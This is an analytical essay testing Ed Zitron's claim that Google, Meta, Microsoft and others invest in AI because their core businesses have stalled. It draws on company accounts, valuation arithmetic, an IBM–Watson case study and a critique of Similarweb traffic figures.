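# Ed Zitron's claim that big technology companies spend on AI because their core businesses have stalled

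## What Zitron claims and the terms needed to test it

Ed Zitron, a technology critic and public relations executive, argues that Google, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies turned to generative AI because their established products had stopped growing. He says they had no other ideas and are spending enormous sums on data centres out of desperation.

Zitron runs EZPR, a media relations firm, writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. His claim about stalled businesses is part of a larger case, most of which concerns whether AI will ever earn back what it costs. That is a separate question, because a company's AI spending could succeed or fail whether or not its older business is growing. Explaining why the companies spend requires looking at the state of their businesses, and what their executives feared, when they decided to spend.

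### The argument in six steps

Zitron uses *hypergrowth* for the years from roughly 2005 to 2018, when technology companies kept finding huge new markets such as smartphones, social media and cloud computing (renting out computing power over the internet). He uses *Rot Economy* for an economy that rewards growth above the quality of products. His December 2024 essay *Never Forgive Them* describes an industry so fixed on growth that paying customers have become a nuisance to it.

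He put the argument together in *The Rot-Com Bubble*, a newsletter essay of June 2024. A podcast episode of the same name, *The Rot-Com Bubble* (2024), came out on 5 June. The news site Sherwood ran a shorter version that year under the headline *Tech's biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can't solve that for them*. The steps are these:

1. Fewer new people are coming online. Zitron counts 100 million new internet users between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. He calls the approaching ceiling "Max Internet", though he also notes that 2.6 billion people, a third of the world, have never used the internet at all.
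2. Traffic to the biggest websites is falling. Here he relies on estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, which put most of the hundred largest sites well below their 2021 level.
3. Investors will not tolerate a flat business. Zitron sees no reason why Google, Meta or Amazon could not settle for flat growth and respectable profits, except that "the markets would punish it" and that the companies have absorbed the same appetite themselves. He traces the attitude to venture capital. In 2010 the investor Ben Horowitz described being stuck with a small company, even one that brings in cash, as worse than "startup hell".
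4. So the companies squeeze more money from each visit. In the June essay Zitron offers this tentatively, as something that "perhaps" explains why Google and Facebook keep changing their products. He is blunter in *The Slop Society*, a podcast episode about Meta, where he says that the company makes its products worse in order to show more advertisements.
5. They also hunt for the next huge market. Cryptocurrency was one candidate and the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through a headset, was another. Neither caught on as promised. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2021 that he could not overstate how much of a breakthrough the metaverse was, and by Zitron's account Microsoft dropped it two years later for AI.
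6. Generative AI is the next attempt. It has, Zitron writes, "the hint of utility, the scent of a product", and that is enough to sell it to investors as the next boom. Each company hopes for another Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that began as a side project inside Amazon.

Anyone can check the first two steps against data. Steps 3 and 6 concern motive, and the evidence for them is much thinner. In the June essay Zitron cites no internal memos or testimony from executives about why they turned to AI. He writes that he *believes* many of these companies have struggled "behind the scenes" for years to find the next big thing. His main evidence is the spending itself. He says that a whole industry lining up behind an unprofitable tool is "proof that things are getting desperate".

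That inference only works if the tool is useless, or if executives thought it was. If they believed, rightly or wrongly, that generative AI would be worth a great deal, confident companies would have backed it too, and so would companies that merely feared a rival getting there first. Step 6 therefore depends mostly on Zitron's low opinion of the technology. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a 2026 critique, identifies two supports for that opinion in his March 2024 article. One was a set of earnings calls in which companies said AI had had no effect on their business, which was fair evidence at the time. The other was a prediction, which turned out to be wrong, that the models would not and could not get much better.

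### Dying, or growing too slowly

Zitron accepts that these companies are profitable. In early 2024, in *Software Has Eaten The Media*, he listed recent quarterly profits of about $20 billion at Google, $12 billion at Meta and $22 billion at Microsoft. That summer, in *Burst Damage*, he again noted that they were making more than $10 billion in a quarter. In the June essay, while discussing traffic figures, he concedes that there "might be revenue coming from these companies" and that they might still be gaining new users. He argues that neither would save them, because their traffic has flattened.

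Zitron's argument has a strong version and a weaker one. The strong version is that the companies, or the products that made them rich, are dying. The weaker version is that they are still growing, but more slowly than investors expect.

He put the strong version most plainly in a November 2024 talk, which Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger who once worked at Google, quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of Zitron's forecasts. Zitron said of Meta that "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". He added that "none of these companies anymore really know how to grow", naming Google and then Microsoft, and that they would push AI into everything out of desperation to restart growth in "a dying ecosystem". He had said something similar a few weeks earlier, when Google removed Prabhakar Raghavan as head of its search business. Zitron published a newsletter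 about the removal on 21 October 2024. The description of the matching podcast episode, *A Requiem for Prabhakar Raghavan*, says Google is in "deep, deep trouble" and suggests that it "may finally be falling apart".

The Sherwood headline belongs with these statements, but the article is more careful. It includes the same concessions about revenue and new users as the newsletter. It documents a fall in visits, which the headline turns into a claim about businesses. The article's wording is still slightly stronger than the newsletter's. In the newsletter, traffic to sites like Amazon and Google had "effectively plateaued", while in the Sherwood version it had also begun "a slow, painful decline".

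Most of the June essay supports only the weaker version. Zitron writes that the companies know customers still have needs, but that meeting those needs may not bring "perpetual double-digit revenue growth" or impress Wall Street. His third step, that markets punish flat growth, would be unnecessary if the businesses were collapsing. In *The Rot-Com Bust*, a podcast episode of 7 June 2024, he describes a desperation to make generative AI "the next big hypergrowth market", which even a company in excellent health could feel.

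A company's accounts can refute the stronger version of the claim, that the company is dying. The weaker version, that it grows too slowly for its investors, is harder to refute from the accounts because investors can always want more, and it can't be tested if any growth rate counts as disappointing. Zitron's phrase about double-digit growth gives a threshold. If a company's older products still grow by more than 10 percent a year, it does not yet have the problem he describes, though its executives may fear having it later.

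### What the companies sell, and how to read their accounts

The *core business* of each company means the products that earned most of its money before its generative AI spending took off in 2023. In a line each:

- Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, mainly sells advertising beside search results. Search brought in $60.4 billion of Alphabet's $109.9 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*.
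- Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram.
- Microsoft sells office software by subscription, the Windows operating system, and cloud computing under the name Azure.
- Amazon runs an online shop, charges other sellers to trade on it, and rents out computing through Amazon Web Services.
- Apple sells iPhones, along with other devices and the services that go with them.
- Oracle sells database and business software and, increasingly, cloud computing.

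Several of these are *platform companies*, whose products connect users with advertisers, sellers or software makers and earn money from that traffic. Google and Meta are the clearest cases. Zitron's point about falling visits applies most strongly to them, because fewer visits mean fewer chances to show an advertisement. It applies less to Oracle, because a bank that keeps its records in an Oracle database pays for it however many people browse the web.

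Judging whether a business has stalled requires looking at its accounts. An invented company called Pantry, which sells advertising on a recipe website, can illustrate the terms. In its first year, Pantry earns $10 million in revenue and pays $6 million for wages, rent and electricity. It also buys $4 million of servers. That purchase is *capital expenditure*, money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Pantry expects the servers to last four years, so in each of those years it deducts a quarter of their price, $1 million, from its profit as *depreciation*.

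*Operating income* is the profit from running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. For Pantry it is 10 − 6 − 1, or $3 million. *Operating cash flow* is the cash the business brings in before capital expenditure. Depreciation does not reduce it, because no money leaves the company when a server's value is written down, so for Pantry it is 10 − 6, or $4 million (ignoring tax and customers who pay late). *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Pantry spends $4 million on servers in its first year, so its free cash flow that year is zero.

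In the second year Pantry decides to add an AI cooking assistant and buys another $8 million of servers.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 13 |
| Running costs | 6 | 6.5 |
| Depreciation | 1 | 3 |
| Operating income | 3 | 3.5 |
| Operating cash flow | 4 | 6.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 4 | 8 |
| Free cash flow | 0 | −1.5 |

Pantry's profit rose by a sixth in a year when it spent more cash than it earned. Both figures are accurate, because Pantry pays for servers upfront but deducts their cost from profit gradually, as depreciation. Those deductions continue even if it never buys another server. So at the start of a building boom, operating income looks better than it will once the full depreciation is being deducted. Free cash flow can mislead in the opposite direction, by turning negative while the old business is doing very well. The table also doesn't show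 how much of the extra $3 million of revenue came from the recipe advertisements and how much came from the assistant, which is what we would most want to know about Pantry's core business.

A company's *backlog* is the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Company filings use the term "remaining performance obligations". If a supermarket signs a three-year, $6 million contract to rent Pantry's spare servers, Pantry's backlog grows by $6 million on the day of signing, though Pantry has earned nothing from the contract yet. After a year of service, $2 million has moved into revenue and $4 million is left in the backlog. How much of that $4 million Pantry collects depends on the supermarket's ability to pay.

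*Circular revenue* is revenue from a customer that pays partly with money the seller invested in it. Suppose Pantry invests $1 million in a start-up, which spends the $1 million renting Pantry's servers. Pantry's revenue rises by $1 million. The sale raises operating income and free cash flow, but the $1 million Pantry paid out lowers neither, because it counts as an investment. The sale is poor evidence that anyone outside the arrangement wants to rent Pantry's servers, though it isn't fraudulent and Pantry does own a stake that may become valuable. If the stake rises in value, the gain raises Pantry's net profit, the figure at the bottom of its accounts, but not its operating income, so operating income is the better measure for companies that own large stakes in AI start-ups.

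### How Zitron explains the growth since 2024

The companies kept growing after the June essay, and Zitron's emphasis shifted. By July 2025, in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he called the generative AI boom "a mirage" that lacked the revenue or returns to matter. That claim is about whether AI spending pays off, and it could be true whether or not the companies' core businesses have stalled.

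Zitron came closest to explaining the growth in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, an interview on 21 November 2025 with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Bateman suggested that Microsoft and Google would stay profitable, and would not go "poof", if the bubble burst. Zitron answered that he had never said the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres) would disappear. That fits poorly with "kind of a dying company", though a company can decline for decades without disappearing. He said Google and Meta stay so large because they built a massive audience, learned how to make money from it, and hold monopolies over the advertising shown to it, not because of the quality of their products.

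That explains well how revenue can rise while traffic does not. But it also weakens the claim that the core business is in trouble. A monopoly that can keep charging more for the same audience may be bad for users and advertisers, but it does not need rescuing.

In the same interview he called the AI revenue of the cloud companies "a drop in a bucket". He said he was guessing, but he thought each made no more than a billion or two dollars a quarter from AI. He put the annual revenue of Microsoft's Azure at over $70 billion and that of Amazon Web Services at over $120 billion.

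In mid-2026, Zitron restated the thesis in *Revenge of The Business Idiot*. He writes that the hyperscalers' existing businesses "have yet to slow down", and that people wrongly conclude from this that AI is driving the growth. The companies' chief executives, he says, "have no other hypergrowth ideas" and would rather wreck their cash flows than admit that "their core businesses will eventually decline".

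Zitron retreats here from his November 2024 position. He now describes businesses that have not slowed, rather than a dying ecosystem, and places their decline at an unstated date in the future. Nearly every business declines eventually, so no quarterly result could count against the claim. This leaves a version of the weaker thesis, which is about what executives fear, and Zitron gives no direct evidence of that fear in this essay either.

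His other answer to the growth figures is that much of the new money is circular. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, a 2026 newsletter, he says Google had put $10 billion into the AI company Anthropic within seven months, with up to $30 billion more to come, and Amazon had invested $5 billion in Anthropic and a total of $50 billion in OpenAI. Both AI companies rent computing from their investors, so he says the cash "will eventually migrate back". In *Don't Look Up*, also from 2026, he wagers that between 70 and 90 percent of the world's computing revenue depends on venture capital propping up the AI laboratories. He also attributes at least 71 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI and 80 percent of Amazon's to Anthropic, in a passage that the blog beSpacific reposted in May 2026 in *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI*.

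In that passage, Zitron compares Amazon's AI revenue, then running at $15 billion a year, with the $298 billion that he says Amazon had spent on AI assets so far, and gets 0.419 percent. He divided a single month's revenue by the whole outlay. A full year's revenue at the same pace would be about 5 percent of the outlay, which is still small but twelve times the figure he printed. The comparison also concerns whether the spending pays off, as does his estimate, in *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, that the hyperscalers will have sunk more than $1.3 trillion into generative AI by the end of 2026 and would need over $2 trillion of new revenue to justify it.

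The two explanations cannot both be fully true of the same company in the same year. If AI brings in almost no revenue, the old products produced nearly all of the growth and have not stalled. If payments from AI companies make up a large part of the growth, the old products may be weaker than the totals suggest, but AI revenue is not negligible. Zitron could be right about one explanation at Meta, which mostly sells advertising, and about the other at Microsoft or Amazon, which sell computing to AI companies.

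### Luu's reply

The general objection to the thesis is that these companies are still growing quickly. Luu's tables show that revenue and operating income at Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft both grew by at least 10 percent in 2024, in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. The slowest growth was the 10 percent rise in Meta's operating income in the first half of 2026. Luu argues that companies growing this fast don't look like they have run out of ideas and are grabbing at AI because they don't know how to grow. Forrester makes the same point about one product: "If Google Search was dying, you'd see it in the numbers."

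Luu also disputes the links between the steps. Even if search had gone wrong in the way Zitron describes, Alphabet could still grow through YouTube and its cloud business. The fourth step, squeezing more money from each visit, counts against the conclusion. Luu describes a 2013 conversation with an engineer on Google's search team about making advertisements look more like ordinary search results. The engineer expected the change to come over several years, in steps too small for anyone inside the company to fight, because every test of a slightly less distinct advertisement made a lot more money. Luu says this then happened. It gave Google a way to grow, though a shabby one, and Google was already using it in 2013, six years before Zitron thinks the decline set in. So a shortage of visitors cannot have led Google to start making more money from each visit in this way.

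Another of Luu's examples concerns whether Zitron's claims are consistent with each other. Zitron once called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant so unrealistic that the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million users. A company desperate enough to force AI into all its products could raise that number about as high as it liked.

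Zitron does not appear to have answered Luu directly. The closest he has come is an exchange in *Vanity Fair*. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* recounts, with some irritation, that the interviewer asked one question about his wrong predictions since 2024 and that Zitron replied he had learned a lot in those two years.

Luu's figures are close to decisive against the strong version of the claim, at least for the three companies in the tables. They are less useful against the weaker version because they are totals for whole companies. They combine search advertising and office software with cloud contracts that AI companies signed, so they could mask a stagnant older product. Growth in 2025 also doesn't show what executives feared in early 2023, when Meta had just been through a year of falling revenue. By the time of Zitron's talk in November 2024, a full year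 of growth was already on record. In Luu's tables, operating income rose in 2023 by 62 percent at Meta, 21 percent at Microsoft and 13 percent at Alphabet. That is evidence against calling the companies desperate at that date, but some of them may still have started spending because they feared a decline that didn't happen.

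## How to tell a failing core business from a healthy one

Five tests together come close to showing whether a company's core business is failing, which no single line in its accounts can show. The tests are growth of the old products, volume against price, profit before AI costs, timing, and source of funds.

A core business is *failing* if its sales fall after inflation and it loses market share for years, reducing its profit. One that grows by 4 percent a year is slow and may disappoint shareholders, but it isn't failing.

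### Five tests

*Growth of the old products* is the growth in revenue from what the company sold before its AI spending took off, corrected for inflation and compared with the market. Suppose Pantry, the invented recipe website, earns 4 percent more from advertisements than last year while prices rise by 3 percent. Its real growth is about 1 percent. If recipe advertising across all websites grew by 8 percent, Pantry is also losing market share. A failing core business shrinks in real terms and loses share year after year, while a healthy one grows in real terms and roughly keeps its share.

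Reported revenue from older products can mislead because the company decides which sales count as new, and it can relabel an old product. Buying another firm adds revenue that the old products did not earn, and selling a division removes revenue even if no customers left. A strong dollar reduces the value of an American company's foreign sales when they are converted to dollars.

*Volume against price* splits growth into the number of things sold and the average price of each. Revenue is one times the other, so:

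revenue growth = (1 + volume growth) × (1 + price growth) − 1

Pantry's revenue grows by 8 percent if it shows 20 percent more advertisements and charges 10 percent less for each (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08). Revenue also grows by 8 percent if it shows 10 percent fewer and charges 20 percent more. The second case should worry Pantry's owners more, because the company is raising prices to make up for lost volume, and eventually advertisers will refuse to pay them. In a healthy core business, volume rises and the company doesn't need to raise prices to grow.

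Falling prices are normal in computing, though, because chips improve every year. Rising prices can also be a healthy sign if the advertisements have started to sell more goods. Whether growth looks like higher volume or higher prices also depends on the unit. Zitron accuses Meta of showing more advertisements to the same people, which looks like healthy volume growth if the unit is an advertisement, but like a price rise if the unit is a visitor, since each visitor now yields more money.

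*Profit before AI costs* means the profit the old products would have made without the AI project. It falls in a failing core business and holds steady or rises in a healthy one, even if AI spending makes the published profit look poor. Calculating it requires knowing which costs and revenue belong to AI, and companies seldom publish either. Pantry's operating income rose from $3 million to $3.5 million in the year it launched its cooking assistant. If the assistant caused all of that year's extra costs and the recipe advertisements brought in all the extra revenue, the old business doubled its profit to $6 million. If the assistant also brought in all the extra revenue, the old business made $3 million again. The published accounts would be identical in both cases. Profit before AI costs can also mislead because a company can raise its profit for years by firing people while gradually losing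 customers.

*Timing*, meaning whether the slowdown came before the spending, is the only one of the five that bears directly on motive. If a failing core business drove a company into AI, the slowdown should have come first. If sales growth in the old products was speeding up when the spending began, a slowdown cannot have caused the spending, although the fear of one might have. Executives see orders and usage figures long before the public sees revenue, so they can react to a decline that the accounts do not show yet. Even a slowdown that did come first, in a recession for instance, did not necessarily cause the spending that followed.

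The *source of funds* is one sign of a core business's health. A healthy core can pay for the construction out of operating cash flow, while a failing one eventually can't, and the company has to borrow, sell shares or bring in partners. Free cash flow, which people tend to look at instead, is a poor guide on its own. Pantry's turned negative in a year when its business brought in more cash than before, because it bought so many servers. NYU Stern's *Excess Returns and Terminal Value* notes that companies with stable growth tend to reinvest less than fast-growing ones, so low free cash flow is often a result of expansion.

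Operating cash flow is the better first measure. If it is rising and capital expenditure is rising faster, the company has chosen to spend more on building. If it is falling, the core business is in trouble. The source of funds does not show on its own whether the core business is healthy, because a healthy company may borrow when loans are cheap, and a shrinking one can fund itself from its own cash for a long time.

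### Why slower growth can frighten a profitable company

Zitron's third step, that markets punish a flat business, has sound arithmetic behind it. A share is a claim on all the cash a company will ever produce, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The *discount rate* is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for taking the risk. At a rate of 9 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth about 92 cents now. If the cash grows at a steady rate for ever, adding up all the future years gives a short formula:

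price = next year's free cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth)

Damodaran's *Session 9*, a set of New York University lecture slides on valuing companies, relates a company's price to its expected growth. If investors pay 25 times next year's free cash flow, the discount rate minus the growth rate must be 1 ÷ 25, or 4 percent. At a discount rate of 9 percent, they therefore expect growth of 5 percent a year forever. If they decide the company will never grow again, the multiple drops to 1 ÷ 0.09, or 11.1, and the price falls by about 56 percent, even though the company has lost no customers and next year's free cash flow is unchanged. Cutting expected growth from 5 percent to 4 lowers the multiple from 25 to 20 and the price by a fifth.

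So a chief executive can dread a flat year at a company that makes billions. But the formula is crude because it assumes one growth rate for ever, and no company can outgrow the economy for ever. Cornell and Gerger (2022), in *Long-run Growth Rates in Discounted Cash Flow Models*, call this a mathematical limit that practitioners don't always respect. Damodaran, in *Terminal Value*, uses the interest rate on a riskless bond as a rough ceiling, which would permit 5 percent growth only while such a bond pays at least that much. Investors who pay 40 times cash flow at a 9 percent discount rate therefore probably expect some fast years followed by slow ones, rather than 6.5 percent growth for ever.

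Matthews (2018), in *Creative Destruction and the Perpetual Growth Assumption*, argues that new technology interrupts and reverses growth, so a model that assumes constant growth for ever overstates what companies are worth. Growth can also be negative, and a shrinking business can still have value. In one of Damodaran's examples, a company expects $100 million next year, then shrinks by 5 percent a year for good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth $667 million. The constant-growth formula also breaks down during a building boom. A company that has put nearly all its cash into data centres might trade at 100 times free cash flow, which would imply 8 percent growth for ever. If free cash flow is negative, the formula gives a negative price.

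The limitation that matters most for AI spending is that growth costs money. In Damodaran's longer version of the formula, growth equals the share of profit a company reinvests times the return it earns on that investment. Suppose a company has $100 million of yearly profit after tax and a 9 percent discount rate. The amount it must reinvest to grow by 5 percent a year depends on the return its projects earn.

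| Return on new investment | Free cash flow at 5% growth | Value at 5% growth | Value if it stops investing and growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $75 million | $1,875 million | $1,111 million |
| 9% | $44 million | $1,111 million | $1,111 million |
| 6% | $17 million | $417 million | $1,111 million |

With excellent projects, giving up growth costs the owners 41 percent of the company's value rather than 56 percent, because the company also saves the money it would have reinvested. The owners lose the full 56 percent when the company keeps investing but fails to grow. If new projects earn exactly what investors demand, growth adds no value for the owners. If they earn less, stopping them would more than double the company's value. So the formula can explain why executives fear slow growth, but buying growth at any price would be a bad response.

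### IBM and Watson, 2012 to 2017

IBM is an earlier example of the pattern Zitron describes. The old company sells mainframes (large central computers for banks, airlines and the like), business software and technical services. In 2011, its question-answering system, Watson, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM's *2011 Annual Report* announced record revenue of $107 billion, up 7 percent. Revenue grew again in the first quarter of 2012, then fell every quarter until growth returned at the end of 2017, according to Fox Business' *IBM's Reports Revenue Growth After 22 Consecutive Declines*. During the decline, IBM promoted Watson as its future.

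IBM's *Report of Financials* for 2017 gives five years on a consistent basis:

| $ billion | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 98.4 | 92.8 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Adjusted earnings after tax | 18.4 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Capital expenditure | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Total debt | 39.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

IBM's adjusted "operating" earnings are an after-tax figure, unlike operating income in the usual sense. They also leave out some pension and acquisition costs, and a one-time tax charge of $5.5 billion in 2017.

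There was open disagreement about how badly IBM's old products were doing. Darrow (2016), in *Multi-Billion-Dollar Question*, quotes a note by Toni Sacconaghi, an analyst at the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein. Sacconaghi calculated that over four years IBM's favoured new businesses had added $13.8 billion of revenue, some of it by acquisition, while the core had lost "a stunning $29.7B". IBM was shrinking by about 2 percent a year while corporate spending on information technology was growing by 2 or 3 percent.

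In a *Harvard Business Review* interview reposted by the blog Nexus Decode (2017), IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, blamed most of the decline on exchange rates ($14 billion) and deliberate sales of weak businesses ($8 billion to $9 billion). IBM had good reason to sell, because three of the businesses had brought in $7 billion a year and lost about $500 million, according to its 2014 annual report. Rometty called this revenue "empty calories".

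Those two items account for most of the $24.6 billion fall in IBM's annual revenue between 2012 and 2016. But even after adjusting for them, IBM shrank slightly while its market grew and it was constantly buying companies. The adjustments favor IBM more than they appear to. Rometty (2016), in *IBM Annual Report Chairmans Letter 2015*, put the year's fall in revenue at 1 percent, excluding currency effects and the businesses IBM had sold but including the ones it had bought. Sacconaghi excluded both the sold and the acquired businesses. Without any adjustment, revenue fell by 12 percent that year.

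The split between old and new was also blurry. IBM grouped cloud, analytics, mobile, social and security products under the name "strategic imperatives". Their revenue grew by 13 percent in 2016, according to IBM's results in AIwire (2017), and reached $36.5 billion in 2017. Revenue from everything else at IBM fell from roughly $77 billion in 2013 to about $43 billion, partly because of divestitures and currency losses. But IBM conceded that the imperatives were not separate businesses. Its security revenue rose by 55 percent in 2017 partly because customers wanted the encryption in its latest mainframe, and mainframes were among IBM's oldest products. Darrow also wondered how much of the cloud revenue came from existing customers who had moved from an older IBM product. The split therefore exaggerates both the decline of the core and the growth of the new businesses. Relabelling doesn't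 change IBM's total revenue, however, which was falling relative to the market.

IBM published enough about its mainframes to separate volume from price. It measured the computing power it shipped in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the last quarter of 2012, just after a new model came out, IBM (2013) reported mainframe revenue up 56 percent from a year earlier and MIPS up 66 percent, so the price per unit of computing power fell about 6 percent (1.56 ÷ 1.66 − 1). A year later, IBM reported revenue down 37 percent and MIPS down 26 percent, so the price fell 15 percent. Mainframe sales surge with each new model and then sag, so either quarter alone would be misleading. Compared with the last quarter of 2011, IBM shipped about 23 percent more computing power in the last quarter of 2013 for about 2 percent less revenue. Customers still wanted more mainframe computing power, but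 IBM could not turn that demand into revenue growth.

IBM's profit fell faster than its revenue. Its adjusted annual earnings were 30 percent, or $5.4 billion, lower in 2017 than in 2013. In 2014 IBM committed $1 billion to bringing Watson to market, but even if it had charged all of that to one year, it would explain less than a fifth of the fall. Research spending doesn't explain it either, since it fell from $6.3 billion in 2012 to more than 6 percent of revenue, or about $5 billion, in 2015. Most of the decline probably came from the older businesses. Hardware's pre-tax profit, for example, fell by $768 million in the last quarter of 2013 alone.

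IBM's accounts support only a probable conclusion, because the company attributed part of its lower profit margin in 2017 to investment and did not report separately what Watson cost or earned. Mark Moskowitz, an analyst at Barclays, asked for more transparency about income from patents and other intellectual property, "not to mention Watson" (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

The order of events partly fits the idea that IBM turned to Watson out of desperation. Revenue had already started to slip when IBM promised, in its 2012 annual report, to introduce the first commercial Watson products the following year. The $1 billion investment followed in 2014. By early 2016 Rometty was telling shareholders that IBM was becoming a "cognitive solutions and cloud platform company", with Watson at its center. But IBM had built Watson before the decline, during years of record results. A failing core business therefore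 can't explain why IBM created it, though it may explain why IBM later relied on it so heavily.

Judged by its source of funds, IBM would have looked healthy. Free cash flow, by IBM's own definition, was a record $18.2 billion in 2012 and still $13.0 billion in 2017. In 2014 the company spent $18 billion on dividends and share buybacks, eighteen times its commitment to Watson. Capital expenditure hardly changed in five years. Debt rose by $7 billion, but a company that returns that much cash to shareholders is not borrowing because its business can't pay the bills. Unlike Pantry, IBM had plenty of free cash, partly because it was not expanding.

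Several analysts thought the pessimists were wrong about IBM. Katy Huberty of Morgan Stanley upgraded the shares in February 2016, arguing that the transition was going better than most people accepted. CBS News reported that analysts were starting to see IBM as the old guard's "Comeback Kid". Revenue finally grew in the last quarter of 2017, by 3.6 percent, mostly because of currency movements and with some help from a new mainframe. Fortune (2018) quoted the analyst Daniel Ives, who thought the turnaround viable, "albeit at a snail-like pace". A year later IBM reported another fall in quarterly revenue, and it had announced the purchase of another software company, Red Hat.

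Warren Buffett, one of IBM's largest shareholders, had meanwhile sold about a third of his stake. Fortune (2017) quotes him calling IBM "a big, strong company" whose turnaround had been tougher than he expected. Both points were fair, since IBM's core was failing on growth and profit throughout these years, yet the company was still producing more than $10 billion of free cash a year at the end of them. Investors priced IBM roughly in line with the valuation arithmetic. IBM shares worth $100 at the end of 2012 were worth $93 five years later with dividends reinvested, while the same sum in an index of large American technology companies had grown to $258.

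### A failing core and a bad investment

Whether a company's core business is failing is a separate question from whether its AI investment will earn back its cost, but people on both sides of the argument about AI confuse the two. Sceptics conclude that companies must be desperate because the investment will never pay off, while defenders conclude that companies must know what they are doing because profits are up. Neither conclusion follows, since a company can make a good or bad investment in AI whether its core business is healthy or failing.

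| | AI earns its cost | AI does not earn its cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy core** | The company adds a second good business to the first | The company wastes money that it could afford to lose |
| **Failing core** | The new business arrives in time to replace the old one | The company loses the old business and the money it spent on a replacement |

If Zitron's estimates of how little the cloud companies earn from AI are right, those companies belong in the right-hand column, but the estimates don't help to choose a row. Luu's growth figures do help to choose a row, but they don't prove that the spending is wise, which is a question about the column. IBM belongs in the bottom row. Its column is harder to determine from its accounts because they report Watson inside a division, Cognitive Solutions, that took in $18.5 billion in 2017 and also contained a lot of older software.

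The health of a company's core business and the success of its AI investment affect each other over time. A company with a healthy core can borrow so heavily for a failed project that the interest and depreciation weaken the core too. AI can also improve an old product, for example by matching advertisements to readers more accurately, and then part of the return on AI appears as growth in the core. A core can also look healthy in every published figure while a rival prepares to take the business away, so the calculation should then include the cost of not investing. Executives' motives depend on what they believed about both the core and the AI investment when they committed the money.

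Zitron would be partly right in two of the combinations. If the core businesses are healthy and the AI spending fails, he is right about the technology but wrong about why the companies bought it. If the core businesses are failing and AI revives them, he is right about the motive but wrong about the technology.

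## Zitron's web traffic figures and what they measure

Zitron bases his claim that the big platforms have stopped growing mostly on Similarweb's estimates of web traffic. His June 2024 essay lists how visits to well-known websites had changed since 2021 and over the latest year.

| Site | Owner | 2021 to 2024 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| google.com | Alphabet | −5.3% | −0.9% |
| YouTube | Alphabet | −3.8% | −4.4% |
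| Facebook | Meta | −27.7% | −7.7% |
| Amazon.com | Amazon | −11.6% | −2.7% |
| Twitch | Amazon | −17.5% | −11.9% |
| Instagram | Meta | – | +9.9% |
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | – | +17.9% |
| TikTok | ByteDance | – | +11.6% |
| Reddit | Reddit | – | +31.3% |

Two of the four rising sites belong to companies Zitron describes as out of ideas, though he notes that Instagram's growth had slowed every year since 2019. LinkedIn is the only Microsoft site in his figures. Reddit's rise depended heavily on Google Search, which supplied an estimated 58 percent of its traffic (Similarweb, 2024).

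Wikipedia lost 24.8 percent of its visits between 2021 and 2024, almost as much as Facebook. Wikipedia has no shareholders and sells no advertising, so the Rot Economy is an unlikely explanation for its decline. A general change in how people look things up and pass the time could have reduced visits to all of these sites, whatever their owners did.

The two columns of figures don't show a steady decline either. If both periods end in the same month, Facebook lost about 11.5 percent of its visits a year between 2021 and 2023, then 7.7 percent in the last year. The decline also slowed at google.com and Amazon.com. The trend worsened at YouTube and Twitch, and YouTube had slightly more visits in 2023 than in 2021.

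We'd expect a slowing decline if lockdowns had inflated the 2021 figures. Zitron rejects this explanation because, he says, the fall began in 2019, but he publishes percentages only from 2021 onward. He chose 2021 because his most detailed data began then. Similarweb's data service offers 37 months of history, according to Similarweb's *Visits*. In June 2024, that would have reached back to about May 2021, when many countries still had restrictions.

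### What counts as a visit

Similarweb has no access to Google's or Facebook's own traffic records, so it estimates their traffic from four kinds of data: analytics that millions of websites and apps choose to share, anonymous browsing records from people who use its consumer products, data from partners such as internet providers, and public information that it collects from the web. Its models combine these into an estimate for each site.

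According to Similarweb's *Total Visits*, a visit starts when someone opens a page and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A new visit also starts at midnight. An hour of scrolling through Facebook in one sitting therefore counts the same as a ten-second check of someone's birthday, as one visit.

The total counts visits from computer and phone browsers but not use inside apps. Similarweb also leaves out smart televisions, a serious gap for YouTube. It counts each web address separately, so the Amazon.com figure excludes the company's shops at other addresses, such as amazon.co.uk.

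Pantry's recipe website can show how much this matters. In its first year, a million people each visit the site ten times a month, for four minutes each time. Pantry then launches an app. A year later, 700,000 people still use the website exactly as before, and another 500,000 use only the app, opening it 20 times a month for three minutes each time.

| Per month | Before the app | After the app | Change |
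|---|---|---|---|
| People using Pantry | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | +20% |
| Browser visits | 10 million | 7 million | −30% |
| Minutes in the browser | 40 million | 28 million | −30% |
| Minutes in the app | 0 | 30 million | – |
| Total minutes | 40 million | 58 million | +45% |

Pantry had more users and far more chances to show them advertisements, but an outsider who saw only browser visits would conclude that it was collapsing. Browser visits would also fall by 30 percent if 300,000 people had given up on recipes, and the outsider couldn't tell from the visit count alone which had happened.

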